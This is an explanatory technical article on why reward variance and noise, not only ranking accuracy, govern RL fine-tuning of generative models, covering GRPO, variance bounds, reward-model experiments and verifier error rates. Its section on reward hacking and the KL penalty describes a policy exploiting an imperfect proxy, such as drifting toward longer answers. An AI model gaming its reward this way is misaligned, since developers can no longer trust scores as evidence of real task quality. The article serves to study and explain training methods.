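# Why reward smoothness and variance matter as well as reward correctness in fine-tuning

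## Reward signals and the policy gradient

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative models, such as language models and text-to-image models. It starts with a model that can already produce plausible outputs. The model responds to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each output a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use this method to make models more helpful, better at mathematics and programming, or more faithful to the prompt when generating images.

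*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several sources of reward for language models: a model of human preferences, a unit test (a short program that checks whether another program behaves as it should), a mathematical verifier and a rule-based score. People usually ask first whether a reward is correct, meaning that it scores better outputs above worse ones. Correctness matters, but a reward can rank outputs correctly and still train the model poorly. Its scores may lie too close together, change at random from one grading to the next, or be the same for nearly everything the model produces. These problems affect training because of how it calculates parameter changes from the scores.

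### The policy gradient

For each prompt $x$, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A language model's output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward, training seeks the parameters that maximise

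$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in the training set. This is the average reward over the training prompts and over the outputs that the policy produces for them.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible outputs to list. A short piece of calculus makes sampling possible. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. When this goes into the formula for $J$, the gradient of an average becomes an average in its own right:

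$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The algorithm can therefore sample a handful of outputs, compute the bracketed term for each, and take the mean. This is the policy gradient method, and its simplest form is called REINFORCE. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes output $y$ more probable, and the reward is the weight on that direction. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes policy gradient methods as the predominant way to train language models by reinforcement learning.

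If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled output, including the bad ones, and the policy improves only because better outputs are pushed up more. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain why this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, and so is the average of $b$ times that quantity, provided $b$ does not depend on the output it applies to. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the variance of the gradient estimate between samples.

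The natural baseline is the average reward for the same prompt. What remains after subtraction is the advantage: positive for outputs that beat the average, negative for the rest. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, where different outputs share no features inside the model, the logit of an output (its log-probability before normalisation) grows at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \mathbb{E}[R]\bigr).$$

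So how much an output's probability rises depends on how far its reward is above the average and how often the policy already produces it. An excellent answer with a probability of one in a million hardly becomes more likely. In real networks, outputs share features, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of similar ones. This is why above-average outputs only *tend* to become more probable.

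### Eight answers to one problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, applies this recipe within groups. It samples $G$ outputs to the same prompt, scores them, and gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the advantage depends entirely on an output's value relative to its peers on the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that the combination of GRPO with automatically checked answers now underpins most open reasoning models.

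Suppose a model attempts one mathematics problem eight times, and a verifier (a program or model that checks whether an output is correct) gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. Each correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ for each correct answer and $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$ for each wrong one. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

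*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the general case. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. A correct answer then has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and a wrong one has advantage $-k/(G\sigma)$.

| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
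|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

In the top row, all eight attempts fail, so the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, even though the verifier marked every answer accurately. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. Such groups are a persistent problem with pass-or-fail rewards.

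GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, but that mean includes the reward itself, which breaks the condition on baselines. Han and Hu show that this does little harm, because the result is just $(G-1)/G$ times what one gets by averaging over only the other answers, and the learning rate can absorb that constant. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, since it changes how much weight different prompts receive.

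GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so training on a correct solution with a blunder in the middle reinforces the blunder too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats identifying the tokens that contributed to the final score as an open research problem.

### Only the scores count

These formulas take the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities and multiply it by the reward, which is just a number, so the reward does not need to be differentiable. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) relies on this to train a language model to make slide presentations. Its reward has no derivative because it parses the slides' code, applies yes-or-no rules and uses another language model to evaluate the design. That evaluation varies slightly from call to call.

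In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), the method requires only that the output probabilities vary continuously with the parameters. The reward can change abruptly from one output to the next, and the outputs can be discrete, as text is. However, the algorithm learns about the reward only through the scores of the outputs it samples, so even fine, accurate distinctions among outputs that the policy never produces have no effect on the parameters.

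Some image models are trained by differentiating the reward directly instead of using the policy gradient. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps, each of which is a differentiable function of the parameters. If the reward is also differentiable, as a neural network's score for an image normally is, the chain rule gives the derivative of the reward with respect to the parameters. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) train models this way in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, and argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information whenever this derivative is available. The policy gradient uses one number per picture, while the direct method uses a direction of improvement for every pixel. The direct method therefore depends on the slope of the reward. It can't learn from a pass-or-fail score,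 which has zero slope wherever its slope is defined. Schulman and colleagues note that the direct estimate has high variance where a function is rough.

Image models can be fine-tuned with policy gradients as well as with the direct method. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of policy gradient methods for rewards without derivatives. Because nobody can compute the probability of a finished image, one family uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead, and the other uses an approximation based on the model's ordinary training loss.

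### Accuracy, spread and scale

Developers rarely have a score that measures exactly what they want. Such a score would be the ground truth reward, and the score they use in training is the proxy reward. Even rewards that look objective are usually proxies. Shang and colleagues point out that unit tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, and that checks of mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps.

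The usual measure of a proxy's correctness is its accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of output pairs that the proxy $r_P$ and the ground truth $r_G$ put in the same order:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(r_P(y) - r_P(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y) - r_G(y'))\bigr].$$

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs of outputs it is tested on, so its accuracy on a public benchmark can be misleading if the policy being trained produces different kinds of outputs.

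Accuracy takes no account of distance. A proxy that scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 is exactly as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0. Reward variance measures what accuracy leaves out, namely how far apart the scores lie for outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_P(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[(r_P(y) - r_P(y'))^2\bigr].$$

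In the group with two correct answers out of eight, the reward variance is $0.433^2$, or about 0.19. The definition of reward variance includes the policy, so the same proxy can have a high variance for one model and a low one for another. For example, a proxy's scores may run from 0 to 1, with nearly all of that range separating gibberish from fluent prose. A model that always writes fluently would then get scores that differ very little, so the variance would be low. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes learning slow no matter how accurate the proxy is.

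Gradient variance, as distinct from reward variance, is how much the estimated policy gradient changes from one sample of outputs to the next. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time and the verifier is flawless, a group of eight outputs will contain exactly two correct answers about 31% of the time and none about 10% of the time. The update therefore differs from group to group even though neither the model nor the verifier has changed. It is generally better for gradient variance to be low and reward variance to be high.

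Scale is the simplest of these properties. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the reward variance by $c^2$ but does not change accuracy. It also makes a plain policy gradient $c$ times as large, whereas GRPO cancels the multiplier by dividing by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither variance nor accuracy, and the baseline removes the constant from the update.

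### Random and systematic error

Proxies go wrong in two ways that affect a learner very differently. Reward noise is error that varies randomly between gradings. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam write the observed score as $R_i = R_i^* + \eta_i$, the true score plus a random disturbance. Systematic error recurs on the same kind of output, as when a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2".

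Gupta and Joshi distinguish between random and systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or response. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Both false negatives and false positives can be random even if the verifier rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. The test is whether the policy can learn to trigger the error, as it can when a keyword causes it.

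### Two meanings of "smooth"

People call a reward smooth for either of two reasons. One is that it has many grades. A binary reward has two values, say 1 if a program passes all ten of its tests and 0 otherwise, while a graded reward might give 0.7 for passing seven and so distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The other is that the reward changes little when the output changes very slightly. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure the opposite quality, sharpness, as the average drop from an image's score to the worst score within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

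$$S = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[r(y) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} r(y + \epsilon)\Bigr].$$

Neither property implies the other. A neural network that rates pictures on a continuous scale gives finely graded rewards, but its rating may jump when a few pixels change imperceptibly. A binary reward is coarse, but it is constant except at the boundary between pass and fail. Sharpness also applies better to images than to text, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

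### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the ground truth reward stays flat or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true performance. Wahi (2026) includes the milder case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where the score rises but the quality of the work does not change.

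Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are constant rewards and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy can therefore order every pair of outputs correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, and a proxy scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. If a policy shifts from an even mix of the worst and best answers to always giving the middle one, its average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while its average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Training that continued to the proxy's maximum would eventually reach the best answer, but training often stops well before that.

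Developers also hold the policy back on purpose. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r_P(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The second average is the divergence, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty is optional. Standard GRPO includes it in the training loss, but Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam set $\beta$ to zero and rely on clipping, which limits how far each update can shift the probabilities of individual tokens.

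Passaro and colleagues give the best attainable policy under this penalty as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_P(y)/\beta}$. This policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two outputs by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by 7.4, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.2. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on this optimum as halving $\beta$. The distances between scores therefore affect the final policy as well as the speed of training.

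## How the spread of rewards sets the speed of learning

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and a policy gives each a probability of 1/4. A "wide" reward scores the answers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, from worst to best, while a "narrow" reward scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Both rewards rank every pair of answers correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

Suppose the policy is a softmax with a separate logit for each answer. It exponentiates the four logits and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. The gradient on each logit is again the answer's probability times its advantage. Under the wide reward, the average score is 0.5, so the gradient on the best answer's logit is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Under the narrow reward, the average is 0.515, so the same gradient is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375, about 33 times smaller. The other three gradients shrink by the same factor.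 With a learning rate of 1, a single step raises the best answer's probability from 25% to 28.2% under the wide reward, but only to 25.1% under the narrow reward.

With one prompt and exact gradients, multiplying the narrow reward by 33 removes the slowdown, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would do this automatically. Real training is harder because thousands of prompts share the same parameters and learning rate. A proxy may spread its scores widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and a learning rate high enough for prompts with narrowly spread scores would be far too high for the rest.

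### Why close scores give a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that something similar happens in any model that picks its tokens through a softmax, as language models do. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for each prompt

$$\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)]\bigr\| \;\le\; 6LJ \cdot \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)]^{1/3},$$

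where $L$ is the maximum length of an output in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the model's logits can respond to a small change in its parameters.

The proof splits the outputs into those whose rewards are within some distance $c$ of the average and those whose rewards are further away. The gradient depends on how much the expected reward differs between one choice of token and another. For the first group this difference is at most $2c$, so the group contributes at most $2LJc$ to the gradient. An output in the second group can contribute more, but such outputs are rare. Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\operatorname{Var}/c^2$, so together they contribute at most $4LJ \operatorname{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c = \operatorname{Var}^{1/3}$ makes the two limits add up to the bound.

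The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good. The result also holds for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that clips its updates, at the start of each iteration. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not remove the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with closely spaced scores still contribute little to it compared with other prompts.

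Razin, Zhou and colleagues then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the model's rewards were low but hardly varied. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model's rewards on these prompts. Compared with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), it also did worse on the datasets where such prompts were more common. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding the policy for being more random all failed to solve the problem.

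A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better and reduced the number of prompts with nearly constant rewards. On some datasets, supervised fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised fine-tuning on all of them. The models are tiny by current standards, so these results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs today.

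### A minimum training time

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will stay slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues show that it can't. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, and let $V_0$ be the proxy's reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Without a KL penalty,

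$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2} \cdot V_0^{-1/3}.$$

Adding a KL penalty can change the constant but not the exponent. The rise $\gamma$ can be in the proxy reward, the ground truth reward or any other reward within the same range.

The proof follows the variance through training. If $V$ is its value at a given moment, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\, V^{4/3},$$

so a low variance also grows slowly. Solving this inequality shows that $V$ stays low for a time proportional to $V_0^{-1/3}$. During that time the gradient is small, by the earlier bound, and the parameters hardly move. A policy whose parameters have hardly moved gives almost the same outputs as before, so its average score can't have changed much under any reward. This is why a proxy with low variance holds back the ground truth reward too.

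According to the formula, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. Razin and colleagues prove a stronger version, with an exponent of −1/2, for a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every output as in the four-answer example. In that example, the variance is 0.139 for the wide reward and 0.000125 for the narrow one, a ratio of about 1,111. The tabular formula therefore gives a 33-fold difference in minimum time, which exactly matches the difference in their gradients, while the general formula gives only a tenfold difference.

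The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples and takes steps of finite size. $J$ could also grow during training and make up for some of the lost speed. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high. The bound can't be used to predict how long a real run will take, because $L^2$ is in the denominator and makes the minimum time for answers hundreds of tokens long far too small to be informative by itself. The theorem does show how training time scales with variance.

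### When a less accurate reward teaches faster

Suppose the wide reward is the ground truth, and we add a third proxy, the misordered reward. It gives the best answer a score of 1 but ranks the other three backwards, with 0 for the second best, 0.01 for the third and 0.02 for the worst. It gets three of the six pairs wrong.

| Reward | Scores, worst answer to best | Accuracy | Variance | Gradient on best answer's logit | Initial rate of increase in true reward |
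|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 100% | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.0347 |
| Narrow | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 100% | 0.000125 | 0.00375 | 0.00104 |
| Misordered | 0.02, 0.01, 0, 1 | 50% | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.0305 |

At the start of training, the misordered reward raises the average true reward about 29 times as fast as the narrow one, and nearly as fast as the ground truth. Its mistakes barely slow learning because they involve three answers that all score below average and lose probability anyway.

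Razin and colleagues construct two extreme examples for tabular policies. For any starting policy, the first is a perfectly accurate reward that makes learning arbitrarily slow, because it ranks all outputs correctly but squeezes their scores into a tiny interval. The second gives one good output a score of 1 and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Learning with this second reward still takes time at most proportional to $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the starting probability of the good output $y$.

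A fuller version of the theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, a model learns quickly from some rewards and slowly from others, so the result does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The importance of spread also depends on how one uses the reward. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, and the narrow reward would work as well as the wide one.

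### The best reward depends on the starting policy

Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward does too. A geometry problem might have two good solutions, one using algebra and one using a diagram, and a reward might give +1 to the algebraic solution and −1 to everything else. If a model finds the algebraic solution 20% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64. If another model usually tries diagrams and finds the algebraic solution once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is 0.0004. A reward that gave +1 only to the diagram solution would suit the second model better.

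Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that no single reward is best for every starting policy. The competing policies start with the same average ground truth reward, so the difference in speed does not come from one policy being better at the start. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to the policy therefore can't reliably identify the best one for a given training run.

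For a binary reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. The variance is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) uses this to choose how to intervene in a model's attempts at a task, aiming for a success rate of 50%. It also notes that in methods such as GRPO, the variance of the gradient estimate depends on the same factor, $p(1-p)$. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore give a strong signal, but individual updates on them also vary more.

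### Testing the theory on a language model

The theorems don't show whether variance matters in ordinary training, which uses sampled gradients and a large neural network. Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgments would have been expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a simulated ground truth. They relabelled the answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with ArmoRM, then trained proxy reward models on 80% of the prompts and fine-tuned the policy on the remaining 8,284.

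They trained five proxies on answers from the starting policy and UltraFeedback, with the starting policy supplying 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the answers. They also built a flattened version of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of every pair of answers but removes nearly all the distance between their scores on those prompts. Before training, they put all the rewards on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for 5,000 sampled outputs.

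| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

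Because the rewards are on a common scale, each has a total variance of about 1 over all prompts and answers. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that total that lies between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The other three quarters come from differences in average score between prompts, which the policy gradient can't use because the baseline subtracts them.

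The policy then trained with RLOO, sampling two outputs per prompt. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt and does not divide by the standard deviation. Training on flattened ArmoRM raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs (each half a pass through the prompts), training on a proxy even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

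Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.283 on the policy's own outputs and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's outputs. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.940. This makes sense because variance helps the policy raise the proxy reward quickly, and accuracy determines how much of that rise carries over to the ground truth reward.

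Only six reward models were compared, and one was built to be accurate but produce slow learning, which helps explain the negative correlations for accuracy. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's outputs, so they can't show which of the two made the difference. The evidence that variance matters separately comes mainly from flattened ArmoRM and ArmoRM itself, which are both perfectly accurate but led to slower learning than some of the proxies.

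In one robustness check, which used the smaller Pythia-1B, Razin and colleagues divided each reward by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gave every reward the same average variance, and therefore the same minimum time under the theorem, but the original variances still correlated with how fast the policy improved. Something other than average variance must have contributed, possibly the rewards' accuracy on the policy's own outputs or how evenly their variance was distributed over the prompts.

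### Where a wide spread is not enough

Accuracy matters more in longer training runs. When Razin and colleagues kept training on a proxy, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM, and in some cases it could fall because of reward hacking. With more accurate rewards, the policy also tended to reach a given level of ground truth reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A high-variance proxy therefore has its greatest advantage in short runs, which are common because developers often stop after a few epochs to avoid reward hacking.

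A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, where the most accurate of the four scored 90.9, and it did not produce the largest rise in ground truth reward. The most accurate reward model did not always do so either, and which reward model worked best depended on the language model being trained, as the theory predicts.

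Initial reward variance can also be a poor predictor of later learning. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can settle on a mediocre output and stay there for a very long time. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The initial variance is about 0.32, but the policy first moves almost all its probability to the mediocre output. Nearly every sample then earns 0.8, so the variance falls close to zero. If the mediocre output also had a reward of −1, the initial variance would be only 0.04, but the policy would reach the best output sooner.

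Shang and colleagues also tested accuracy on a larger scale, training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in ground truth reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of the measure that ignored errors unlikely to do harm. This supports the claim that accuracy alone predicts the gain poorly, but it does not show that variance explains the rest.

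*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, gives similar but more mixed evidence. RewardBench scores broadly tracked the quality of the reward models, but a higher score did not always improve results on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. The report attributes much of the difference to how easily the policy could exploit each reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable and gave the best style-controlled ArenaHard scores.

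More direct support for the importance of variance comes from a related problem. *p1* (2026) studies how to improve a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, instead of its parameters. The experiments optimised the system prompt for one question at a time, using ten questions from AIME 24, a mathematics competition. The gain in training reward rose linearly with how much the reward varied between system prompts.

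The same paper separates the variance between system prompts from the variance between repeated responses to a single system prompt. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the choice of system prompt accounted for more of the variation, so good system prompts were easy to identify. On AIME, repeated responses varied more than system prompts did, and the differences between system prompts were much harder to detect. A large total variance is therefore not enough for fast learning if most of it comes from something the optimiser doesn't choose.

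The simplest way to spread out rewards that are close together is to multiply them all by a constant, but in preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this did not change the trends they had observed. Their explanation is that when the true gradient is close to zero, noise may dominate an estimate from a few samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise along with the signal. They suggest sampling more outputs per prompt or training reward models to leave larger margins between better and worse answers, but how best to increase the variance remains an open question.

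## How random and systematic errors in a reward change the gradient

The harm a reward error does depends partly on its size and partly on whether it repeats. Averaging over many samples removes random errors but not systematic ones.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose again that a grader reports $R = R^* + \eta$, the true score plus fresh random noise that averages zero for every output. The expected policy gradient is then

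$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R^* + \eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^*\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid x,y]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^*\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigr].$$

The middle term disappears because $\eta$ averages to zero for each output, so the expected gradient is the same as with the true scores.

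Individual updates vary more, though. If $\eta$ has variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ and the errors on different outputs are independent, the noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{N}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\bigr]$$

to the variance of a gradient estimated from $N$ outputs. A baseline can't reduce this part of the variance, since it can't anticipate random errors. Sampling more outputs does reduce it, and so does grading each output several times and taking the mean.

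Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam give the signal-to-noise ratio of the advantages as $\sigma_{R^*}^2/\sigma_\eta^2$, the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the noise. When the ratio is below 1, most of the difference between one advantage and another is noise. They estimate that the noise in a language model's design scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With that much noise, the wide reward from the four-answer example has a variance of 0.139 and a ratio of about 14. The narrow reward has a ratio of 0.0125, and averaging 80 gradings of every answer would raise it to 1. Multiplying the narrow reward by 33 doesn't change the ratio, and neither does GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because both scale the noise and the signal equally.

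Their own reward for slides is a weighted average of six components, three of which hardly vary between gradings. This reduces the noise in the total to about 0.03. But averaging also shrinks the real differences that the noisy components measure, so it helps most when the steadier components also score good slides higher than bad ones.

### Flipped verdicts

With a binary reward, an error turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that fail. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, a wrong answer earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$. The average observed reward $\tilde r$ is therefore

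$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, r^*.$$

These errors don't average to zero, since wrong answers earn too much and correct ones too little. But the average error is the same for every answer within each group, so once the baseline removes the constant $a$, the expected gradient keeps its direction and is only scaled down by $1-a-b$. This factor is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, $(1-b)-a$, known in statistics as Youden's index, $J$.

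If a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, the expected reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In the earlier group of eight answers with two correct, the expected mean reward becomes 0.275 instead of 0.25. A correct answer's expected reward is then 0.525 above the mean instead of 0.75, and a wrong answer's is 0.175 below it instead of 0.25. Both distances are 0.7 times what they were.

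Random flips also add variance to the rewards. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, the difference between correct and wrong answers now contributes 0.092 to the variance and the flips contribute 0.108, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.85. Training needs roughly twice as many answers to estimate the gradient with the same relative precision as it would without flips.

In GRPO, how much the gradient shrinks also depends on how hard the prompt is. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that flips multiply the gradient by $(1-a-b)\,\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. With the same error rates, this factor is 0.68 on a prompt that the model solves 25% of the time. It is only 0.23 on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, because nearly all the passes are false and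 they inflate $\tilde\sigma$. Random flips therefore weaken learning most on prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves.

### When learning reverses

If $a+b$ exceeds 1, the retention factor is negative. For example, a verifier that passes 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones has a factor of −0.1. Wrong answers then receive more reward than the average and correct ones less, so the policy gradient makes wrong answers more probable, and more training makes the model worse.

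Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the probability $p$ of a wrong answer. When a model has just two kinds of answer, good and bad, GRPO's expected push on the logit of the bad kind is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two kinds' average advantages, and that difference is $J/\sigma$ in favour of the good kind. Converting the change in the logit to a change in probability brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$, so with learning rate $\eta$ (not the noise term above),

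$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy only drifts. Rad and colleagues used artificially flipped rewards to train Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

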